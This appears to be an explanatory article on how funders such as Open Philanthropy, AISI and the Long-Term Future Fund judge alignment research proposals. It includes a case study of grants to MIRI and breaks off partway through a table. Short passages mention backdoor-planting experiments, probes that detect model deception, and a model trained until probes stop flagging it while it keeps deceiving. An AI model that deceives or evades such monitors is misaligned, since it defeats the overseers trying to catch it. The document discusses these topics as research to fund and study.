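# How grantmakers evaluate proposed alignment research projects

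## What a funder has to decide about a research proposal

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend and avoid harmful behaviour. They work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and small non-profits, and many of those outside the companies depend on grants. Philanthropic foundations and governments award these grants, usually before anyone can show that the research will work.

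Grantmakers can check some kinds of proposal much better than others. An empirical proposal describes experiments on existing models. In one common design, researchers plant a backdoor in a language model, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and then test whether standard safety training removes it. A reviewer can ask in advance which models the researchers will use and what result would count as failure. In a theoretical proposal, the applicant promises proofs or mathematical explanations, for instance of why trained networks generalise well in some cases and badly in others. The reviewer can examine the question and the assumptions, but nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists. Conceptual research clarifies concepts, arguments or mathematics, and has no experiment to measure progress. If an applicant wants to work out which future AI risks deserve most attention,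 for example, the reviewer has little to go on except the applicant's earlier writing.

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, put backdoor tests among its favourite topics in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, and set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk. A preference for work that reviewers can check cannot fully explain these choices, because the same high bar applied to designing more transparent language models, which is largely a matter of building and testing.

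### Who pays

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

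Alignment research proper gets only part of this. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, counted about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That would be 7% of the year's total, though the two counts probably include different kinds of work. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for junior grantmakers by the training programme MATS.

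Other funders gave far less in 2025. For several of them, the only figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose compiler says its numbers are often best guesses. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $400 million, is 14% higher than the funder's own, which gives some idea of the margin of error.

- Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and recommends grants to them. It directed about $60 million in 2025, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* expects about $350 million in 2026.
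- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025. The same bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $250 million.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans about $100 million for 2026.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which a group of evaluators advises the investor Jaan Tallinn. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the year's recommendations at $34.33 million, of which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million to AI. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates $20–40 million.
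- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million for more than 60 projects in the first round, and AISI thinks a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research. It gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025 and may give $20 million in 2026.
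- Manifund hands budgets to regrantors, people who award money on their own judgement. About $6 million went through it in 2025, in 234 grants.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, for just under $35 million in all. EA Funds, which ran it, has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million.
- Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, borrows the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure. *Closing the LTFF*, the farewell post of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, gives $15–25 million as the likely size of its first round.

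The average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was about $43,000. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, which does alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. That is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence.

### From expression of interest to renewal

Many grants begin without an application. In active grantmaking, the funder identifies a gap and recruits someone to fill it. In an older description of its process, Open Philanthropy expected to find most of its opportunities through its own searching and networking. Researchers whom no funder has thought of have to apply, as in the hypothetical case that follows.

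A postdoctoral researcher and an engineer ask a funder for $200,000 for a year of work. They plan to train probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect when the model gives an answer it internally represents as false. For comparison, a second model will try to detect the same deception from the text alone.

Applicants start with an expression of interest (EOI), a short first application that the funder uses to decide whom to invite to write a full one. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words in its 2025 call and expected to reply within two weeks. Most applicants are rejected at this stage, when the funder knows least about their projects. AISI received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 (about one in eight), and funded 60 of those.

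The pair gets through and now sends a research plan, a timeline and a budget. A grant investigator, who examines the application and recommends a decision, takes over the case. She talks to the applicants and to people who know the subject, and she may also change the project. Under the procedure in AISI's *How to apply* (2025), a research sponsor spends four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, and a panel that does not include the sponsor then assesses it. This help is good for the project, but it makes the proposal a poorer guide to what the applicants can do alone.

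Whatever forms the funder uses, the investigator has to decide whether the problem matters, whether the method could work, whether the applicants can carry it out, whether the research would happen without the grant, and whether it could do harm.

To show that their problem matters, the applicants need a theory of impact, a step-by-step account of how the project's output would reduce risk. Here the probes have to work, AI companies have to run them on models in use, and somebody has to act when a probe raises an alarm. If the investigator doubts that any company would run the probes, she will see little value in them even if they work very well.

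The grantmaker can find a weak point in the method without running an experiment. To train a probe, the two applicants need examples of deception, but a model's wrong answer may just be a mistake. They can instruct the model to lie so that they know which answers are lies, but a probe trained on those answers may miss deception that nobody asked for. The grantmaker can ask for a pilot result, or for a test on a kind of deception absent from the training examples. If the applicants had instead proposed to prove a theorem about when such probes must succeed, she could have criticised its assumptions but would still have had to guess whether they could prove it.

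A funder can judge the applicants by their papers, their code and the opinions of former colleagues. This evidence matters more the less the funder can check the method, so an unknown applicant with a conceptual project is in the weakest position.

The funder also wants to know the project's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what would happen with the grant and without it. The grant may change nothing if an AI company is already running the same experiment or another foundation is ready to pay for the project.

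A successful project can still cause harm. Once the probes are public, a developer may train a model until they stop raising alarms, and the model may go on deceiving in a way the probes miss. The developer would then be more confident in a model that is no safer. Funders also worry about harm to themselves. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the departing managers writes that many of the grants the fund was most excited about also created the most legal risk for its parent charity, including grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Over time the manager came to consider only what the charity could comfortably handle. A list of grants doesn't show what is lost through this kind of caution, because it omits the projects that were ruled out.

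Published criteria cover these questions unevenly. AISI asks whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its resources are likely to deliver. These criteria cover the problem, the method and the people thoroughly, but they include no question about harm from the research. They also include no direct question about what would happen without the grant, although an innovative project is less likely to happen anyway. According to MATS, Coefficient Giving's technical team writes up possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness is relevant to whether others would do the work, but harm is not one of the headings. Reviewers may still consider harm.

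The investigator writes up her view and recommends funding. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. The funder has also shortened its investigations. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, whereas the 2025 call for proposals allowed roughly two months from the full proposal to a decision. It is too early to tell whether the faster decisions are worse, because the funded research has hardly begun.

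Payments begin after legal checks. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears against reports on agreed milestones, and at the end its staff review a final report to see whether the project met its agreed outcomes. Suppose the invented pair deliver everything they promised, and their probes catch three kinds of deception but miss a fourth. When they apply for renewal, the investigator knows far more about them than she did a year earlier, but only a little more about whether probes will make AI safer.

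Renewals can be much larger than first grants. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four years. A first grant can therefore lead to a large commitment, and an applicant who is turned down early may never produce the results that would have changed the funder's mind.

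### Why the judgement is hard

A grant may produce a paper within a year, but whether the work reduced the risk depends on AI systems that do not exist yet. Open Philanthropy warned in its 2025 call for proposals that many techniques that might make early transformative AI safe seem likely to break down as capabilities advance. So a method can pass every test available during the grant and still fail on the more advanced systems the funder wanted it to make safe.

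Alignment research has no agreed measure of progress. A funder of malaria nets can estimate how many deaths the nets prevent, but alignment researchers disagree about which failures are likely, and therefore about which results count as progress. The usual academic substitutes, such as citations, mostly measure how much attention a paper received.

Few people can judge such proposals well, and those who can often know the applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund chose to rely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it wanted to fund, according to *Closing the LTFF*. Some people have worked for or advised one funder and led organisations supported by another. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project, and he now leads the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is one of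 the AISI project's expert advisers, and Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. None of this implies favouritism. An insider may know that an applicant's last project quietly failed, which an outsider couldn't learn from the application form. But an insider may also share the applicant's blind spots. Even in established sciences, expert reviewers often disagree about the same proposal.

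### Where the line falls

After judging every proposal, a funder still has to decide where to stop funding. The funding bar is the lowest expected value, or score, at which it will fund a proposal. The marginal grant is the one it would make with slightly more money, or drop with slightly less. If a funder has $1 million and five better proposals at $200,000 each, the invented pair comes sixth and gets nothing. A new donor who adds $200,000 pays for the pair's probes, however good the first five projects are. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants of this sort to other donors, beyond the level that Tallinn funded.

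Errors in judging proposals matter most near the funding bar. If a funder can support five proposals, overrating the best one changes no decision, but slightly misjudging the fifth or sixth can change which of them gets funded. Consistent with this, Coefficient Giving removed steps from its grantmaking process, especially for grants clearly above its bar.

Staff time, rather than money, sometimes limits which proposals a funder can support. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it does, and evaluating a $200,000 proposal takes time that could go to one for $20 million. A small project can therefore miss out even if it would return more per dollar than a large one. EA Funds gives this as a reason for its new fund, whose grants will typically be under $150,000. It argues that it is rarely practical for big institutions to evaluate small grants or reply within weeks.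 EA Funds made this argument while raising money, but Coefficient Giving's account of its own staff shortage is consistent with it.

The Transformative AI Fund also expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing, and counts on an occasional great success to make up for the rest. This approach is called hits-based giving. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $100,000, each with a 5% chance of producing a result the funder values at $5 million. Each grant has an expected value of $250,000, two and a half times its cost, but the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

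If the funder was too optimistic and the true chance was 2%, each grant was worth only what it cost, and the chance of 20 failures rises to about 67%. That is less than twice the chance of 20 failures if the funder's judgement was good. Someone who began with even odds on whether the judgement was good or poor should end, after $2 million and several years, at about 65 to 35 in favour of poor. This assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently. If all 20 rest on the same idea about how AI systems will work, they may fail together, and the funder learns even less about its judgement from counting the failures.

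## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016–2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and spent its early years publicising the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, most of it in a programme called Agent Foundations. Researchers in this programme use conceptual argument and mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. They hope that understanding this would allow designers to build AI systems whose reasoning people can trust.

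Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, despite doubting the value of MIRI's research throughout. It published its reasons for the first grant, along with many of the reviews it had commissioned and MIRI's reply to them, so outsiders can follow that decision in unusual detail.

### What the reviewers read

MIRI worked outside academia, and Open Philanthropy knew few people with the right background to judge MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy decided to have experts read individual results, and MIRI sent five from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy.

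Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, which arises when a question has a definite answer that would take too long to work out. Nobody has computed the 10^100th digit of pi, but it seems sensible to give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1 here, because the definition of pi determines the digit.

- *Inductive Coherence* offers a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them. If two claims cannot both be true, for example, their probabilities add up to at most 1.
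- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* offers a way to learn patterns in the results of computations when some results arrive very late.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, treats approximation algorithms in Bayesian terms.
- The result on logical induction, which combines the aims of the first two, had no written paper yet.

The fifth result, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the software cannot rely on every proof written in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar built a partial workaround in which each version can check a successor that relies on slightly weaker assumptions, for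 a number of steps that the designers set at the start.

Four AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written results so that two of them read each one. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were outside reviewers. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential for the time being, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

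Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid older papers on which Christiano might have collaborated. The five results were therefore not a fair sample of MIRI's best work. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, had drawn up a different list. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) explained that he counted the first two papers above as a single result, making four in total, and had included another paper, on a problem in game theory, that he thought more likely to impress outsiders than any of those four. The selection was better suited to judging whether MIRI should hire more people than to judging how much it had achieved.

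### Good work and relevant work

Open Philanthropy put separate questions to its two groups of reviewers because a research result can be hard, new and correct without making AI any safer. To assess technical quality, it asked the outside academics whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to obtain, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. To assess relevance, it asked its own advisors how far each result advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like it would reduce the risk from AI.

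Open Philanthropy published the reviews of three papers, without the reviewers' names, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

| Paper | Outside reviewers: how hard would it be for others to do this? | Advisors: how promising is it as safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need less than a year | One: fairly typical. Another: less promising than usual |
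| *Inductive Coherence* | One gave no answer, and one could not judge | Between "no special claim to relevance" and less promising than usual |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | One: an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write it up correctly. Another: a competent graduate student would need a day or two | Less promising than usual, or "no special claim to relevance" |

The paper on self-checking programs shows why the separation matters, because a better proof would not have changed one advisor's opinion of its value to safety. The advisor thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was still "really unexcited" about it as safety research. They expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, using logic only where it helped, and doubted that a problem about proofs would arise in such systems.

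Outside expertise was useful for judging quality, but it had limits. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found gaps in the proof of its main theorem and thought they would take considerable effort to fix. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The same reviewer suggested that a simple standard method might work. Soares replied that the paper already contained an example designed to show that this method fails. If he is right, the reviewer missed part of the paper's purpose despite finding a real weakness in its proof.

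Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive overall, except for the self-checking paper. Its advisors compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially more. The five results were only part of what the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015 paid for, so the comparison is less damning than that figure suggests.

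The advisors generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgment of the research's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisors thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if someone pursued them well.

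### Reviews that MIRI expected

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to forecast them. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a good outside review and *Asymptotic Convergence* 8%, and both were received coolly. He gave the self-checking paper 10%, but its one outside reviewer was warmly positive. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. He gave no paper more than about a 20% chance of a good rating from an advisor on importance for AI risk, and none of the published ratings was better than typical.

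MIRI also claimed that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the unenthusiastic reviews don't show whether it had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, gave a reason in an email that Soares reprinted. He expected the techniques that matter in the end to have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. On this view, saying that a competent student could derive a result in two days is not a criticism of it.

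However, a research programme making no progress could use the same defence. Open Philanthropy saw no better test than the reviews, apart from long conversations with MIRI and other researchers, which it was already having. The self-checking paper counts somewhat against MIRI's claim. It impressed its outside reviewer, who had no special knowledge of MIRI, so reviewers were not bound to be indifferent.

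Soares thought the disagreement about relevance came mainly from two beliefs that had little to do with the papers. He was much more pessimistic than the advisors about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more optimistic than they were that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Reviewing individual papers could not have settled either belief, and someone who accepts both has good reason to fund MIRI even if its early papers are modest.

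### Why the first grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The full $1.5 million would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but Open Philanthropy rejected that amount, mainly because of doubts about Agent Foundations. It settled on $500,000, which was close to what it expected to give good but not the best academic groups in the field. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

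Open Philanthropy was unsure how far to trust the reviews, and this counted in MIRI's favour. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If his view was closer to the truth, the research could be very valuable, and few conventional funders would pay for it. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to draw new people into the field and to sustain an unusually pessimistic view of how AI could go wrong.

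Open Philanthropy based some of its reasons for funding MIRI on past work. MIRI had been writing about the problem of giving AI the right values since 2001, when few others were, and the advisors generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review. Paying for past work may be fair, but it does not make the funded research more valuable. Open Philanthropy added that MIRI's past influence had been hard to predict and might recur, which does bear on the value of future work.

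Besides its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject, and it worried about MIRI's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year, but said it would probably stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

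### What logical induction proves

In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI released *Logical Induction*, which presents the result that most of the reviewers had not seen. *Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary betting market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow process searches for proofs and outputs theorems one at a time.

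The traders in this market are computer programs that run reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses never pass some fixed amount. "Logical Induction" proves that an algorithm can set the prices so that none of these traders exploits the market.

Suppose, for example, that the market keeps charging 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if a distant digit of pi is 7, for one digit after another, and that the digits behave as if they were random. A trader can sell one share for each digit, wait for the answer, and pay out $1 about one time in ten. The trader gains 10 cents per share on average and can repeat this forever. The price in an unexploitable market therefore has to move towards 10 cents.

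The same condition implies many other properties. For example, the probabilities become consistent with the logical relations between claims, and for whole families of theorems they approach 1 long before the proofs are found.

A reviewer could value logical induction for how much it derives from one simple idea. It also solved a problem left by the earlier papers. *Inductive Coherence* handled logical relations and *Asymptotic Convergence* handled patterns, but the simple methods for each did not fit together. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone and said the interesting part was how they related. According to the anonymised reviews, the advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* was unenthusiastic but could imagine becoming more excited if MIRI succeeded in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning. Logical induction does reconcile them, and meeting a condition the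 advisor had named in advance is better evidence of quality than praise from someone who had set no standard.

The same advisor's main objection still applied. The advisor wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably with limited computing time, but the guarantees of logical induction hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

### One enthusiast and twelve others

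In 2017 a machine learning researcher sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The funder did not name the researcher, but said they were interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding by the machine learning community. It had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the review was a large part of the reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The grant provided $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate, and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

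The review was only one reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant to a lab on the basis of such a review, and that this one mattered because of everything it already liked about MIRI. It had also made several more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Its advisors' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable.

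Under hits-based giving, an average rating can mislead. Suppose ten experts score two projects on a ten-point scale. The first project gets a six from everyone, and the second gets a three from nine experts and a ten from the last. The first has a much higher average, but a funder that relies on rare successes has more reason to look closely at the second. Reviewers who do not understand an unusual project may also give it a low or middling score because they see no value in it. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

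However, a funder that consults enough reviewers will eventually find one who is enthusiastic about almost any project. Twelve people had reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, so the enthusiast was at least the thirteenth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of experts would be enthusiastic about a very valuable research programme and 5% about one of little value. If the first twelve reviewers would have been lukewarm either way, only the thirteenth review is informative, and it multiplies the odds that the programme is very valuable by six. If all thirteen could judge equally well, a single enthusiastic review among the thirteen divides those odds by about six and a half.

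The answer therefore depends on whether the lukewarm reviewers could recognise good work. They could probably judge quality, since they found gaps in a proof and picked out the one paper that few people could have written. But most of them had not seen the work on logical induction, and their opinion of weaker papers is poor evidence about a stronger one. The enthusiastic reviewer's opinion could reasonably count for more than theirs on whether MIRI was capable of excellent mathematics.

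The four advisors had thought about the relevance of MIRI's research and discussed it with one another for a day. Their main doubt was whether future AI systems would resemble anything MIRI studied, and a new theorem did not resolve it. The public case for the larger grant is weakest on this point, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the 2017 review and outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher thought logical induction would make AI safer or simply thought it was excellent work.

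Support from an enthusiast of that standing is a good reason not to reject a project, especially when a small grant would show whether the enthusiasm is justified. A grant that covers half of an organisation's budget for three years needs a stronger justification. The funder should at least find out which of the sceptics' objections the enthusiast can answer. Open Philanthropy may have done this privately.

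Open Philanthropy's reference to a "nontrivial chance" is close to the general argument for hits-based giving. But many unusual projects have a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, at least according to their supporters. The argument favors MIRI over other projects competing for the money only if MIRI's chance was better than theirs.

### A committee sets the amount

Open Philanthropy set the size of the 2019 and 2020 grants by averaging committee members' proposals, where it had previously relied on one programme officer to recommend a figure. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors. They read material from several large grantees, met to discuss it, and then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations. Members could also hold some money back for later.

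Open Philanthropy averaged members' proposed amounts, rather than deciding by majority or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement. It also hoped that involving more people would make the amounts less idiosyncratic. Under averaging, one enthusiastic member can raise a grant but cannot set its size alone. If four members want to give an organisation $1 million and a fifth wants to give $10 million, the average is $2.8 million, whereas a majority vote would produce $1 million.

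The committee's figure for 2019 was $2,652,500 over two years, including an addition that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Its figure for 2020 was $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders supplied the money, according to an update in MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

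Annual support had grown almost ninefold since 2016, but Open Philanthropy now gave only a few sentences of public explanation. For both grants, it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. Because the 2020 figure was an average, it could reflect moderate support from everyone or great enthusiasm from one or two people, and a donor deciding whether to follow Open Philanthropy's lead would want to know which. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was not providing as much oversight as it would like, and that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations were deeper than they were.

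Outsiders also had less of MIRI's work to examine, because MIRI had announced in late 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI before he ran Redwood Research, wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that most of his technical work was private and that he could not answer many questions about it. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that its support would probably end without a stronger case. The committee may have seen private results in the material MIRI submitted, but others could not easily check whether MIRI had made that case. Logical induction had strengthened the case for the quality of MIRI's research, but nothing comparable had appeared in public on its relevance.

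Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to specialist teams.

### What MIRI said later

In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI wrote in a strategy update that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in these directions to make them the main effort. Much of this research was private, and it was separate from the Agent Foundations research that the reviewers had read in 2016. In January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

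Later events give some support to the sceptical advisors. They had thought MIRI's agenda least likely to help if the most capable AI systems came from deep learning, as today's do. The 2020 admission also reflects badly on that year's grant, to the extent that the committee was paying for the private research. A single failure is weak evidence against a funder that expects most of its bets to fail, though this was one of its larger bets on alignment research at the time.

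MIRI still did not concede the original argument. By 2024 it was pessimistic about technical alignment research in general, including the approaches that Open Philanthropy's advisors had preferred to MIRI's. Soares's claim that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning remains untested, because nobody has had to align a system much more capable than people. If he is right, the advisors were wrong about what was needed, even though MIRI failed to supply it.

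## The Long-Term Future Fund: scoring small applications

Before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, one programme officer had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda. The Long-Term Future Fund could not investigate applicants so closely. Its average grant was less than a tenth the size of that first MIRI grant, and it received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, guessed in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the fund ran on about one and a half full-time jobs. At 1,800 hours a year per job, the managers had about three hours per application, and that time also had to cover all their other work for the fund.

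The fund paid for work meant to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially from AI and pandemics. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Anyone could apply at any time, for anything from a few months' salary for a graduate student to the first budget of a new organisation.

### From application to score

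About 40% of applications to the Long-Term Future Fund failed an initial triage, according to the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund that compared the process with its own. Each remaining application went to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who read it in detail, often interviewed the applicant, and sometimes called references or consulted an outside expert. The investigator then wrote a short assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their scores.

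The fund approved an application if its average score was above a bar. Other staff then checked that the grant was compatible with charity law. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), fund managers Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh wrote that the bar was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, and that the fund had raised it to 2.9 by August because money was short.

If three managers give a proposal scores of 4, 3 and 1, the average is 2.67. With that average, the fund would have funded the proposal in June 2023 but rejected it in August.

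An enthusiast has less influence here than on Open Philanthropy's committee, which averaged sums of money, because scores are capped at +5. If two managers give a project 1 and a third gives it 5, the average is 2.33, which falls short of a bar of 2.5. Opponents have more power, because a score of −2 can block a project at a bar of 2.9 even if the other two managers give it 5. The rule favours projects that nobody dislikes, which is odd for a fund that hoped for rare successes.

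The managers softened the rule by adjusting their votes. In principle, zero meant that a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant that the project would do harm even if it cost nothing. One manager who weakly suspected harm would still give a low positive score so that more confident supporters could win the vote. Another gave a negative score but offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly. So two managers with the same opinion of a project could give it different scores.

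The scores also did not measure value for money. The managers mainly asked how likely an application was to reach the bar, and took less care with applications clearly above or below it. One manager, answering questions about the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 grant recommendations, guessed that colleagues explicitly estimated costs and benefits for 5–20% of grants.

### What the managers looked for

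The team also ran the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which was devoted entirely to AI, and published its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. The managers wanted a clear theory of impact and preferably a record of good work. They did not insist on AI safety experience if applicants had shown ability in other ways. They asked what additional money would achieve, because a researcher who uses $100,000 well may have no good use for millions. They were also open to hits-based giving.

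The team also gave credit for what a grant would teach funders. It was the first to pay Robert Miles to make videos explaining AI safety, partly to find out whether videos could work. Other funders then doubted the value of technical communication outside papers and dense blog posts. The team now counts the grant among its better ones. Learning whether an approach works would not justify repeating a grant once everyone knew the result.

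Some criteria concerned the field as a whole. The managers wanted it to grow in a healthy way, so they avoided funding people who might commit academic fraud or make it hard for others to question ideas. They also tried to screen out projects that might do serious harm, especially research that would speed up AI progress and leave less time to make AI safe, or that would make a dangerous system look safe and encourage complacency.

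The ARM Fund didn't assign weights to these factors, so two managers could agree on the facts and still give different scores. Zhang said that colleagues disagreed over how to weigh possible benefits against possible harms, and over what to do when an applicant had strong endorsements but no manager believed in the idea. They also disagreed about pay. The fund normally offered 70% of what an applicant could earn elsewhere, which for a graduate student in a technical field would be far more than a university pays.

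It was hard to judge from an application whether a project would cause harm. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) describes, without names, an applicant who had endorsements and used the right vocabulary. After careful reading, the managers still could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable, and the fund rejected the application.

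How strict a funder should be about harm depends on how bad the worst projects are relative to how good the best are. Austin Chen of Manifund answered Zhang with an example of 100 projects, in which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest achieve nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of net good. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything does 1,000 units of net harm.

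A screening procedure that catches every harmful project but also rejects half of the best ones would lower the expected total from 600 to 500 in Chen's first case and raise it from −1,000 to +1,000 in the second. Chen believed the first case was closer to the truth. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor in a start-up can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant might pay for combative and unconvincing outreach, or for someone who handles dangerous information badly.

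Neither Chen nor Kaufman offered evidence from actual grants. A graduate student funded for a few months can rarely do much harm, so Chen's first case probably fits most of the fund's applications. Kaufman's worry seems better founded for public outreach and biosecurity, where one person with poor judgement can do damage that is hard to undo.

### Just above and just below the bar

To show donors what their money would buy, Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and calculated how far down the list various sums would cover. They then combined real applications into fictional ones. Each row below gives a project that the fund could afford with that much money for six months, but not with the smaller sum in the row above.

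| Money for six months | Bar | Fictional project |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science spends a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
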